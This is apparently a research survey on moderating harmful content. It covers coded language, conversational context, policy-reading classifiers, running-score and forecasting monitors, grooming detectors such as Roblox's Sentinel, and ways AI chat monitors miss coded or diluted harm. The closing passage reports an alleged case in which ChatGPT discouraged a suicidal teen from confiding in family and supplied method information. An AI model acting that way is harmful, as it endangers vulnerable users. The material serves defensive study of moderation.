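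Ten example posts worked well for Incels, but with the same number the model defined only 73.5% of the Stormfront words correctly. Stormfront members rely more on acronyms and symbols that can't be understood from the surrounding words. Examples can also mislead the model. "Apache" is part of a meme that mocks transgender people, but all ten sample posts were about actual helicopters.

Training a model in one language carries over only partly to another. De Kock and colleagues further trained a smaller multilingual model on millions of forum posts, then tested how well it rated the radicalism of other texts. Its scores rose by up to 5.2 points in English and by less in French, as expected given that the forum posts are mostly English.

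Chinese adds another difficulty because many characters sound alike. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, collected 500 real posts from the Chinese platform RedNote in which users had replaced words with sound-alikes, half of them to disguise something offensive. One reads "This building is sheltered from the wind" and sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". Of the posts flagged by the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, 88% were offensive, but it missed 46% of the offensive posts. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step made them worse. GPT-4o explained at length why the sentence about the building was harmless. Giving GPT-4o the pronunciation alongside the characters raised its F1 score from 0.597 to 0.651, so part of the problem was that it had not taken the sound into account.

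The highest F1 score on the coded reviews was 0.78. Comparing scores across the studies doesn't show whether review codes are easier to detect than insults, or whether Chinese is harder than English, because each study set a different task with a different mix of posts. The mix strongly affects what share of flags are correct. Coded reviews made up 12% of the benchmark but only 0.35% of the restaurant reviews that the researchers read in full. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 92% of the coded reviews in the benchmark, and 67% of its flags were correct. At the same error rates, it would flag about 32 coded reviews and nearly 600 others among 10,000 ordinary restaurant reviews.

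### What outside experts add

The codes in these studies came from people. De Kock and colleagues got theirs from paid doctoral researchers in sociology who specialise in the two forums. Mendelsohn and colleagues drew their glossary from academic work and community wikis. Specialist organisations also publish explanations, which are sometimes the only adequate source. For example, Llama 3.3 incorrectly expanded the Ku Klux Klan acronym "KLASP" as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". It stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremism, has an entry for it.

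A company that relies on such sources inherits their blind spots. In de Kock and colleagues' study, only one expert judged each forum's full word list, and the researchers suspect that their experts knew recent slang better than older slang. Sasse and colleagues warn that their system reflects American culture and English, and that it could single out the speech of minorities or expose coded language that protects activists. Their benchmark and the *Silent Signals* dataset, which supplied its Reddit posts, both depend heavily on the Mendelsohn glossary. If that glossary misses a community, the research built on it is likely to miss it too.

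Some entries are also a matter of political judgment. The glossary includes "cut taxes", "working class" and "public school", which can carry a hidden racial meaning in some speeches but have none in most conversations. Including them is reasonable in a research tool, but a company that filtered on the whole list would flag a lot of ordinary political talk. Outside experts are most useful when they explain how a group uses a term and give examples, and the company decides for itself what to do about the term.

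If a list is published openly, the group can also use it to learn which of its codes outsiders have worked out. De Kock and colleagues share their data only with verified researchers who agree to conditions on its use.

### Classifiers that read the policy

If the classifier is a language model that reads the policy, as Willner describes, a moderator can act on an expert's tip about a new code by adding one line to the policy, without retraining the model.

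OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model built for this purpose, which anyone can download and run. It takes a written policy and a message or whole chat, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The policy could explain that "weeding" means gardening to most people but an attack on a family to one group, and give a few examples of each. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and says it can update that tool's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. In March 2026 the company added prewritten policies on teen safety (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*).

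In OpenAI's test, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard judged each text under several policies at once. It got every verdict right for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning (*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*). Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. With five policies and independent errors, a model that is right 86% of the time on each would get all five right less than half the time. But OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI did not report how well the model applies a newly added code.

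The other drawback is that reading a policy and reasoning about it takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which chats Safety Reasoner will examine. That makes sense for plain language, but a small classifier that misses the coded meaning of "weeding" won't pass the chat on to the model that was given the glossary.

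Later work has tried to make classifiers more efficient and better at interpreting posts. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that can write out its reasoning only for the cases it predicts will be hard. It may well predict that a coded message will be easy, because codes are meant to look harmless. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Shieldstral, a small model designed to handle changing policies, on posts from the social network Bluesky. The model had to run ten times per post, once for each type of harm, with the full policy included each time.

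A longer glossary does not guarantee that the model will use it. *LPG* (2026) reports that classifiers which reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on safety habits learned in training. Its remedy is to have the model first consider what the writer wants, then pick out the relevant rules, and only then give a verdict. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found a similar weakness in image classifiers, which often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow a changed rule. This matters for codes because a glossary entry requires the model to treat a harmless-looking word as dangerous, contrary to what it has learned about the word.

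*Case as Judge* (2026) replaces the policy text with a library of past decisions. Its system finds earlier posts that resemble the new one and takes a majority vote of their labels, so moderators can change its behaviour by editing the library. They could add a single example of a code as soon as it was confirmed. But editing the library doesn't change the model that measures resemblance. If that model doesn't capture what "weeding" means to the group, it may match the next coded post to gardening tips.

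### Who notices a new code in a private chat?

None of these systems identifies new codes. The Chinese review codes became known because readers found them funny and shared them, and journalists wrote about them. Extremist codes spread on forums that researchers can read. Chats with an assistant have no such outside readers, and the company's own staff read very few of them, for good privacy reasons.

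The company can still use outside knowledge. If a group discusses its code on a public forum and then uses it with an assistant, a specialist who follows the forum can supply the term, and a policy-reading classifier can start checking for it the same day. The company could also search its stored chats for earlier uses of the term.

Searching private chats for codes that nobody has reported is harder to do and harder to justify. Following links between accounts works on a forum, where members reply to one another, but assistant users don't interact with each other. Comparing communities is also difficult, because the company would first have to sort its users into groups. Chats do offer one clue found nowhere else, which is that when a user corrects an assistant for taking a word literally, the correction may explain the code. But users correct assistants often, nearly always about something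 innocent, so a monitor that collected these corrections would mostly collect ordinary misunderstandings from private conversations.

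## Judging a message by the messages around it

A glossary does not help when a message uses ordinary words but gets its meaning from the conversation. Suppose a forum user writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself." In reply to "I ate the whole birthday cake before anyone got home", this is friendly teasing. In reply to "I came out to my parents last night", it is abuse. In reply to "Gay people belong in prison", it is counter-speech, a reply that opposes someone else's hate.

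A classifier that reads only the reply has to give it the same score all three times. It therefore can't catch the abuse without also flagging a joke and penalising the person who objected to hate.

### What to show the classifier

The remedy that takes the least computation is to add the parent, the message that the reply answers. This roughly doubles the text the classifier has to read, and it settles all three cases above. It fails when the parent is also unclear. If a friend had asked "Do your parents know you're gay?" and the parent were the answer, "I told them last night", it would no longer contain the word "gay", which the classifier needs to judge the reply. *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) gives a real case from Reddit, where the comment "No u" was abusive because it continued an exchange that had begun with a homophobic insult three replies earlier.

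Another option is to judge a message alongside a fixed number of nearby messages. *Conversation-Based Multimodal Abuse Detection Through Text and Graph Embeddings* (2025) used a set number from both before and after the message. Later messages can show how people took a remark, but a system that waits for them acts after the target has read the remark. Any fixed number is also a guess. Conversations in the paper's dataset averaged about 550 messages, and in a busy group chat the last ten may belong to a different discussion.

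Giving the classifier the whole thread avoids the guess but takes more computation, and every model has a limit on how much text it can process at once. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) asked language models to predict from the earlier comments whether a discussion on GitHub, a site for programmers, would turn toxic. When a thread was too long, the study cut the earliest comments. That is reasonable if a quarrel flared up recently, but if it began much earlier, the cut removes the insult or explanation that started it.

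A summary can cover a history too long to reread, which is the idea behind OpenAI's safety summaries. But the model or person writing it has to guess what will matter later. "The user shared some family news" is an accurate summary of the coming-out message, but with only that summary, the classifier couldn't recognise the reply as abuse. A summary also omits the exact wording, which a monitor may need to recognise a code.

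### How often people change their minds

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two groups of crowd workers judge the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the parent comment and the discussion's title. The groups disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine of these were judged toxic only with the context and four only without it. The researchers had first tried showing more of the thread, but workers tended to ignore the context completely. To make sure workers read the parent comment, the researchers asked them whether it was more or less toxic than the comment they were judging.

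*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) made the same comparison with 10,000 comments from an existing collection. Ten people had already rated each comment without its parent, and five new people rated it with the parent. The share of raters who called a comment toxic changed for 33.9% of the comments, usually downwards, but the yes-or-no label changed for only 5.3%. The larger figure overstates the effect of context, because different people rated the two versions, and some shares that are possible with ten raters, such as 30%, are impossible with five.

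Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) found a much larger effect in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, where 38.3% of judgements changed when people saw the parent comment. They collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments by searching for hate words in either the reply or its parent, and asked people to label each reply as hate, counter-speech or neutral. Counter-speech was the hardest to recognise without the parent. Of the replies that people labelled as counter-speech with the parent in view, only 26% had received that label without it, while 55% had been labelled neutral and 19% hate. For instance, "You're a sick person" looks like an insult until the reader sees that it answers a crude sexual remark.

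Much of the gap between 5% and 38% probably comes from how the researchers chose the comments. Most randomly chosen comments are harmless on any reading, so seeing the context doesn't change how people judge them. A moderator's queue of flagged posts is probably more like the Reddit sample.

### Why the classifiers gained so little

Pavlopoulos and colleagues also trained classifiers on a larger set of Wikipedia comments. They measured how often a classifier scored a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would get 50%. Versions of Google's language model BERT got 73–76% without the parent comment and 73–75% with it. Google's toxicity tool Perspective rose from 79.3% to 81.9% with the parent's text, but the difference was small enough to be chance. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) reviewed the results to date and found that adding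 context did not improve classifiers and sometimes made them worse.

This is puzzling, because people clearly do use the parent. The likely explanation is that training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on labelled examples, and the easiest way to do that is to ignore the parent. If 5% of 10,000 examples depend on context, a model that ignores every parent can still get the other 9,500 right. The remaining 500 are hard to learn from, since some parents make a reply worse and others make it harmless. Parents can also mislead the model. Angry comments often get calm answers, so a model that counts the parent's swear words against the reply will make new mistakes on ordinary examples.

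The tests had the same problem. Only about 1.5% of the Wikipedia comments that people judged in context were toxic, so each test set of 2,000 comments contained about 30 toxic ones. A classifier that had learned to use context could have labeled only a few more of them correctly, too few to noticeably change the overall score. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that context doesn't help a classifier.

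Xenos and colleagues confirmed part of this explanation by running Perspective on their comments with and without the parent comment. Including the parent made no visible difference over the whole collection. But it reduced the error on comments whose human scores had shifted by at least 20 percentage points. The error on those comments stayed high, probably because Perspective was trained on labels from people who never saw the parent comments.

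One remedy is to train on more examples that depend on context, but these are rare and hard to find. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, whether seeing its parent comment would change people's judgement of it. The 250 comments the model picked from two million included clearly more context-dependent ones than 250 random comments did. A platform could use the same tool to decide when to check the parent. It would probably flag "NO!!", which is obviously a reply, but miss "The gardeners will be on Elm Street this Saturday", which looks complete on its own.

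Many replies in the Reddit pairs depended on context, and the parent did help a little. A classifier built on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, had an F1 score of 0.58 without the parent and 0.61 with it. Additional training data raised these scores to 0.61 and 0.64. Negation and rhetorical questions still accounted for more than half of the errors the researchers examined from the best version.

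### What newer classifiers gained

Nouri and colleagues argue that the form of the context matters as well as the amount. They used about 25,000 Reddit comments that annotators had judged with access to the earlier thread. About a third of the abusive comments depended on that context. A classifier given the earlier comments pasted together with the reply had an F1 score of 74.2 out of 100, slightly below the 74.5 of a classifier given only the reply.

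Their own system follows the reply structure instead. It turns each comment into a list of numbers, then updates each list with a weighted mix of the numbers from neighbouring comments. Training determines which neighbours count most. After three updates, information from three replies away has reached the comment the system is judging. To save memory, the system keeps at most 25 comments, roughly the ones a Reddit user would see when writing the reply.

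This raised the F1 score to 76.2, and running more than three rounds did not raise it further. The system's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 74.1% on comments that depended on context. It also rose from 81.7% to 84.2% on comments that did not, so part of the gain may not come from understanding the conversation.

*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reported larger gains from adding information about the target, the person a reply is aimed at. The study tested four types of classifier using 153,144 Twitter replies, about 16% of them abusive. F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.84 with only the text of the reply, and from 0.82 to 0.91 with the best mix of features for each classifier. The useful features came from what people had posted, such as the wording and length of the tweets. Facts about the target's account, such as the number of followers, contributed almost nothing.

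These gains don't show that the classifiers learned to use the parent message to interpret a reply. Most of the labels came from Perspective, which scores each text by itself, although people checked some of them. "You should be ashamed of yourself" would get the same label from Perspective after the birthday cake as after the coming-out. Several of the added features also describe the reply itself, including its length and tone. The results are also unstable. The classifier that scored 0.91 dropped to 0.56 when the researchers added account data. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), a position paper, argues more broadly that context is part of what makes a message toxic, so a toxicity label for an isolated text leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure.

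Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calling the Bluff*, worked on dialogues in which people keep changing their wording or wrap a harmful purpose in harmless talk. Their system, BRACE, divides the judgement into four steps:

1. It identifies the topic of the dialogue.
2. It marks words that may matter, including signs that the speaker is quoting, rejecting or warning against something.
3. It estimates how severe the harm is.
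4. It assigns a category, such as violence, gambling or suicide.

The researchers used 60,000 dialogues in Chinese, English and Spanish and kept 9,000 of them for testing. BRACE reached an average F1 score of 0.93 across the categories, compared with 0.70 for a weak baseline, a simple classifier on top of the same, unchanged language model. In a smaller comparison, BRACE scored 0.91 and a model that the researchers had fully trained for the task scored 0.85.

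Even the smaller gain is weak evidence that BRACE can distinguish harmful dialogues from harmless ones. A harmless dialogue about gambling also carries the gambling label, so a system can get a high category score just by recognising the subject. Removing the four-step chain from one version lowered the category score by ten points but left the score for separating harmful from harmless dialogues at 0.877.

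*Calling the Bluff* also tested directly whether models use context. The researchers wrote 60 pairs of dialogues, with both dialogues in a pair ending in the same sentence. In one, the speaker was reporting or opposing something, and in the other, endorsing it or recruiting for it. The models judged both dialogues correctly in at most 3.3% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. The error rates for one version of the full system imply that it gave both dialogues the same verdict in 50 pairs, judged both wrongly in 9 and judged both correctly in one.

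The models were small, and nobody outside the team checked the labels, so these figures can't predict error rates on real chats. But they show that a classifier can score above 0.9 on a benchmark while almost never using context correctly.

Widely used moderation tools also often miss harmful comments whose meaning depends on the thread. For *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), Lee, Shin and colleagues had language models write trolling comments to fit existing Reddit discussions. Four classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation tool and Perspective, caught between 5.7% and 19.9% of them. The same classifiers caught more than 90% on average in three older collections of hate speech. Five people who saw the threads judged a sample of 100 comments with 88.8% accuracy.

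The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the classifiers. Half of the comments in the human sample were harmless comments a model had written to be helpful, which made them easy to tell apart from trolling. Trolling is also broader than the hate and threats that moderation classifiers mainly look for. Still, people recognised most of the trolling once they had the thread, so the thread contained information that classifiers could have used.

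### Finding a few harmful lines in a long text

Current language models can read a very long thread at once, so a platform no longer has to choose a few messages. But a model may overlook a harmful line among hundreds of harmless ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, using small versions of three open models, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from existing collections into numbered lists and asked each model for the numbers of the harmful ones. Most lists had between 600 and 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 20 to 200 sentences at about 30 tokens each. The researchers ran each setting on 128 random lists.

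As the lists grew longer, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences. To see whether dilution was the cause, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added only harmless ones. Recall and precision both fell. The models still estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well, but they often picked the wrong ones.

Results also improved as the share of harmful text rose from 5% to 25%, which gave the best balance between finding harmful sentences and leaving harmless ones alone. At 50%, the models found even more of the harmful sentences but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones. The position of the harmful sentences had a smaller and less regular effect. In lists of 1,500 tokens, Llama 3 did best when they were in the first third and worst when they were in the last. It also found explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse, which suggests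 it would have more trouble with coded language.

Checking every sentence separately would avoid dilution but bring back the problem of wrong flags. When Llama 3 judged sentences from a hate speech collection one at a time, it found 89% of the hateful ones, but it flagged 71% of all the sentences when only 38% were hateful. When it judged them in longer lists, the number it flagged was much closer to the number that were hateful.

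These experiments used random, unrelated sentences. In a real conversation, the surrounding messages can disguise a harmful line or explain it, which makes it easier to find. The models tested were also much weaker than today's best models, which would probably lose less accuracy over 6,000 tokens. The tests don't show how much accuracy today's best models would lose over a conversation many times that length.

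### Monitors that read whole chats

An AI company already holds both sides of a chat, with no other people's discussions mixed in, so collecting the context takes almost no extra work. Reading it still costs money. A monitor that rereads the whole chat after each new message will have read 5,050 messages by the hundredth, instead of 100, unless it can reuse its earlier work or keep a running score.

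Cutting the oldest messages saves money but is risky in these chats, because users often explain their situation at the start. *Calling the Bluff* kept only the latest eight turns of dialogues that were too long for its model. Suppose a man begins a chat by describing his rage at his former partner, and forty messages later asks how to find out when somebody's shift ends. A monitor given the last eight turns might see only a question about working hours.

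Keeping the whole transcript preserves the explanation but may make it hard to spot. Three alarming sentences in a long chat about a coding project would make up far less than 5% of the text, the lowest share in most of Ghorbanpour and Fraser's tests. The assistant's replies could also distract a monitor from the harm. In one example from *Calling the Bluff*, the language model Qwen3.5 called a dialogue harmless because it gave too much weight to later safety advice and overlooked an earlier suggestion to infect somebody the speaker disliked. Assistants often give safety advice, so a monitor with this weakness could make the same mistake often.

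A good monitor would probably judge the latest exchange twice, once by itself and once with the full transcript. It could also quote the lines it based its verdict on, so that a reviewer can find them without reading hundreds of messages. None of these studies tested this design on chats with assistants.

Reading the full transcript can also clear an innocent user. People paste in abusive messages they have received and ask how to answer them. A monitor that sees only the pasted text may mistake the victim for the abuser, much as annotators mistook counter-speech for hate when they couldn't see the message it replied to.

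Fiction and research are harder to judge because the surrounding messages can make a message more or less worrying. A death threat in chapter twelve of a novel looks alarming by itself but harmless after the first eleven chapters. But if the victim has the name, street and daily routine of a neighbour the user complained about earlier, the scene is more worrying. Similarly, a question about a forum's slurs may come from a researcher sorting posts or from someone who wants to write such posts, and earlier messages may show which.

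On a forum, someone else usually writes the post being replied to, so the author of a reply can't choose its content, but in an assistant chat the user writes most of the framing. A monitor should therefore treat "this is for a novel" as a claim to compare with the rest of the chat, for example by checking whether the story needs the details the user wants. To do this, it must distinguish describing something from endorsing it, and the models in the paired test did worse than chance at that.

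## Detecting harm that builds up over many messages

Reading a message in context helps when that message is the harmful one, but grooming, gradually escalating threats and a person's decline towards suicide may not include any single harmful message. An adult might ask a child about school, later about her parents' working hours, and later still whether she can keep a secret. A moderator would remove none of these questions, and each looks fairly ordinary next to the one before it, so the moderator has to follow the whole sequence to see the danger.

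A monitor for this kind of harm has to decide after every message whether to raise an alert or wait, while the conversation's final length is still unknown. An early alert is more likely to be wrong because it rests on little evidence, but waiting may mean the alert comes after the harm.

### Keeping a running score

The simplest way to follow a conversation is to add up the scores that a classifier gives its messages. The British statistician E. S. Page worked out a careful version of this in 1954, for noticing when a factory process drifts out of line. Statisticians call it a cumulative sum:

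S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the classifier's score for message t, and S_t is the running total after that message, starting from zero. The allowance k is subtracted from each score, so very mild messages add nothing. The total never drops below zero, so a long friendly stretch can't offset later harm. The monitor raises an alert when S_t exceeds a limit, h.

Suppose six messages from one user score as follows, with k = 0.2 and h = 1.0.

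| Message | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.40 |

A platform that flags single messages above 0.7 would flag none of these. The running total reaches the limit at the fifth message and passes it at the sixth, which raises the alert.

Suppose a nurse asks an assistant a long series of questions about medicines, and each one scores 0.25. Every message adds 0.05 to the total, which reaches 1.00 after twenty messages and raises an alert at the twenty-first, even though only the length of the chat has changed. Harmless talk about medicine, crime or war could easily score slightly above zero, so a company using these settings would get many such alerts.

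Raising k to 0.3 fixes the problem for the nurse, whose total then stays at zero however long she goes on. But the worrying user then reaches only 0.80 after six messages, which doesn't trigger an alert. Lowering h to 0.7 restores that alert, but a crime novelist whose messages all score 0.35 would then trigger one at the fifteenth message. The allowance k works only if it falls between the usual scores of harmless and harmful conversations, and those scores vary with the subject and the person.

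The allowance can also hide harm that is thinly spread. With k at 0.3, a message scoring 0.9 adds 0.6 to the total, and six messages scoring 0.2 bring it back to zero. Someone who sent one 0.9 message in every twenty could continue for years without triggering an alert.

### Forecasting when a conversation turns hostile

Much of the research on when to raise an alert deals with arguments between Wikipedia editors. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) tested whether the first comment and its reply can be used to predict that a polite discussion will end in a personal attack. Some topics, such as politics, lead to attacks more often than others, so a model could do well on this task just by learning the topics. To prevent that, they paired each conversation that ended in an attack with one from the same discussion page that stayed civil. They kept an attack only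 if three crowd workers all agreed it was one, and they had workers check that the earlier comments were civil. This left 1,270 conversations.

Conversations that opened with direct questions, or with sentences starting with "you", led to attacks more often. Greetings, thanks and hedges such as "I think" were more common in conversations that stayed civil. Warning signs came from both people. When the future attacker had opened the conversation, the other person's reply also tended to be more pointed than usual, perhaps because they were pushing back.

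Given both openings in a pair, a model using these cues identified the one that led to an attack with 61.6% accuracy, or 64.9% when it also used scores from the toxicity tool Perspective. Guessing would get 50%. Three volunteers voting together got 72% on a sample of 100 pairs. Some of what makes a conversation go wrong evidently isn't in its first two comments, or isn't visible there even to people.

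*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) describes a model that forecasts whether a conversation will lead to an attack and updates its forecast after every comment. The researchers first trained it on a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations to learn how discussions usually unfold, then on a labelled set that they had enlarged to 4,188 conversations. It classified 66.5% of the conversations correctly. When it correctly forecast an attack, the warning came three comments ahead on average, and in over half of these cases it came at least three hours ahead, enough time for a volunteer moderator to do something useful. The order of the comments mattered somewhat, since the model dropped its warning in about a fifth of cases when the researchers shuffled the comments before the one that had triggered it.

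The model flagged 77.1% of the conversations that ended in attacks, but it also flagged 44.1% of those that stayed civil. Half of the test conversations ended in an attack, a far higher share than on Wikipedia. If only 1% of 10,000 conversations ended in an attack, the same error rates would produce 77 correct alerts and about 4,400 wrong ones. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge this problem and say that a real system would need a stricter threshold, which would make it miss more attacks.

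Progress since then has been slow. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, tried to get earlier warnings by changing how the model was trained. This lowered accuracy slightly on carefully labelled data and severely on noisy data. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, ran the same tests on 13 models. The best, Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, reached 69.2% on Wikipedia, against 64.8% for a rerun of the 2019 model. On a larger set of arguments from Reddit, it reached 71.0%. It still flagged more than a third of the civil conversations in both sets. These models are small by current standards, and a stronger one would probably do better, although the 72% that people managed suggests that some of the difficulty is in the task.

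Tran and colleagues also measured how well a model withdraws its forecasts of an attack. They took the share of all conversations in which it correctly withdrew a forecast and subtracted the share in which it wrongly did so. On the Reddit set, Gemma 2 correctly withdrew its forecast in 8.4% of conversations and wrongly in 6.6%, so only about 56% of its withdrawals were correct.

In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers read Reddit arguments one comment at a time and chose after each whether to raise an alert or see the next comment. The most useful finding for a monitor is that, by their second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as the best model but raised false alarms in only 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the model. However, they also missed more attacks than the model, and the sample was small (84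 conversations).

On average, the volunteers raised alerts at a lower level of tension, as the model measured it, than the model did, so they were not simply harder to alarm. They held back when they expected the tension to ease. Tension fell immediately after 61% of the model's alerts but after only 24% of the volunteers'. Kim and colleagues attribute the model's weakness to its training. It is trained on each conversation as it stands just before the end, so it learns to recognise a tense moment better than a conversation heading for trouble.

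The researchers then added a check before each alert. A language model wrote ten possible next replies, and the system held off if at least eight of them calmed the conversation. False alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% of civil conversations, but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 76.1% to 68.4%. Overall accuracy stayed at 70.9%. No single threshold on the original model gave as good a balance between false alarms and missed attacks, even when the researchers chose it by looking at the test answers.

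We don't know how far any of this applies to assistants. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored applying these forecasts to new settings, even another forum. A quarrel also needs two people who provoke each other, and an assistant rarely provokes anyone on purpose.

Waiting for the next reply suits an assistant because the AI company's own model writes that reply, whereas Kim and colleagues had to guess it. The model could answer an ambiguous remark with a question or some calm advice, and the company could use the user's response to decide whether the chat needs an alert. That would be reasonable for a user who is furious with a colleague. With a user who may be about to attempt suicide, waiting one message too long is much more dangerous, so a company should accept more false alarms.

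### What grooming detectors look for

In grooming, an adult builds a child's trust in order to exploit the child sexually. A well-known 2003 description by the researcher Rachel O'Connell divides online grooming into stages. The adult makes friends with the child, then deepens the relationship by asking about school and home. He assesses the risk of being caught, for example by asking where the computer is and who else uses it. He then presses for exclusivity, telling the child that they understand each other and can share secrets, and finally turns the talk to sex.

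The stages give a detector something to look for before anything explicit happens. For example, "Who else uses your computer?" is much more suspicious after two weeks of compliments than by itself. But the stages are only a rough guide. Some offenders bring up sex within minutes, and others skip stages or return to earlier ones, so a system that waited for the full sequence would miss many of them.

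Getting data is the larger problem, because platforms can't publish the conversations of abused children. Many published detectors use chats from a 2012 competition run by PAN, a series of text-analysis contests. Entrants had to identify the sexual predators in a large collection of chats. The winning system flagged 204 people, 200 of whom were among the 254 predators in the test data, for a precision of 98% and a recall of 79%.

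These figures are weak evidence of how the system would do on a real platform. The predators' chats came from Perverted Justice, an American group whose adult volunteers posed as children online. The volunteers wanted evidence for a conviction, so they had reason to keep the conversation going where a real child might have gone quiet, changed the subject or left. The other chats came from sources such as technical discussion channels and a site where strangers, mostly adults, chat anonymously. A classifier could therefore do well partly by learning how people write on each site. The organisers also split chats at long pauses and capped the pieces at 150 messages, which breaks up the gradual development that makes grooming hard to detect.

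The contest also gave no credit for speed. A system that recognised a predator from his last message, when he was arranging to meet the child, scored as well as one that recognised him on the first day. Losada and Crestani proposed a measure in 2016 that penalises delay. They designed it for finding signs of depression in people's posts, but it applies equally well to grooming. A missed case costs 1, a false alarm costs a smaller fixed amount, and a correct alert after n messages costs

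1 − 1 / (1 + e^(n − o))

where o is the number of messages at which the cost reaches one half. If o is 50, a correct alert at message 40 costs almost nothing, and one at message 60 costs almost as much as a miss. That is a strange way to treat a grooming conversation that may run to thousands of messages, in which an alert at message 60 would be a great success. A gentler alternative, latency-weighted F1, multiplies the ordinary F1 score by a factor that shrinks as the typical number of messages before a correct alert grows. Neither measure takes account of what happened in the meantime. Ten messages about homework and ten messages in which a child gives out her address count as the same delay.

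### How Roblox's Sentinel works

Roblox began running a system called Sentinel on real chats in late 2024 and released the code in August 2025. According to Roblox (2025), its users send about 6.1 billion chat messages a day.

Sentinel compares each new message with two collections of examples. One holds ordinary chat from long-standing users with no record of safety violations, from which the system learns the platform's slang. The other holds about 13,000 snippets from conversations that moderators had confirmed as child endangerment. The system turns the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checks which collection it resembles more. It sets aside messages that don't clearly resemble either. "Hey, how are you?" matches the ordinary chat, while "Where are you from?" matches the harmful examples. One such question isn't enough for a flag, but it can lead the system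 to collect more of the user's messages.

Roblox then measures the skewness of a user's scores over time, which shows whether a few unusually high values stretch the set to one side. An average would be less useful because offenders mix a few probing messages into a lot of harmless chat. The usual formula for skewness takes each score's difference from the average, divides it by the standard deviation, cubes the result and averages the cubes. Cubing makes the rare, extreme scores count the most.

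In a made-up example, one user sends 100 messages, half scoring 0.20 and half 0.30. Another sends 95 messages scoring 0.20 and five scoring 0.90. The second user's average is lower, at 0.235 against 0.25, but the skewness of their scores is about 4.1, against zero for the first user. If the five high-scoring messages were spread evenly through the conversation, the running score with k at 0.3 would also miss them.

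Skewness can also miss harm. A user who sent 50 messages scoring 0.20 and 50 scoring 0.90 would again have a skewness of zero, despite being far more alarming. Roblox seems to have allowed for this, since Sentinel also flags users whose messages strongly match the harmful examples overall. It also corrects for volume, so that children who send many messages don't look dangerous merely because more of those messages happen to match. This correction addresses the nurse's case, in which length alone caused the alert.

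Analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, review the users whom Sentinel flags, and their decisions add new examples to the two collections. Roblox says Sentinel helped it submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation in the first half of 2025 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to Sentinel, which caught many of them before anyone could report the user.

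That is good evidence that Sentinel finds cases that other methods would have found later or not at all. It doesn't show how many flags the analysts dismissed, how many offenders the system missed, or how many of the reports proved correct. In the notes that accompany the code, Roblox (2025) says Sentinel is meant to produce candidate cases and accepts some false positives to miss fewer real ones. At this scale, there could be many false positives. The 1,200 reports amount to roughly one for every 900 million messages, and even one wrong flag per ten million would give the analysts about 600 wrong cases a day.

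Roblox also had reasons to present Sentinel favourably. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) reported that the release came while the company faced lawsuits accusing it of doing too little to protect children. Because the code is public, others can at least test it. ROOST, a nonprofit that distributes safety tools, has added Sentinel to its shared collection of models.

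An AI company could build something similar from chats that its reviewers have already judged, and it wouldn't need many examples to start. It would have to choose carefully what to correct for. Sentinel looks for a few unusual messages among many, which suits an offender who is hiding, but a person in growing distress may hide nothing and write about it more and more.

### Hundreds of flags in *Raine v. OpenAI*

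Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI's systems had recorded his decline but no one had acted on it.

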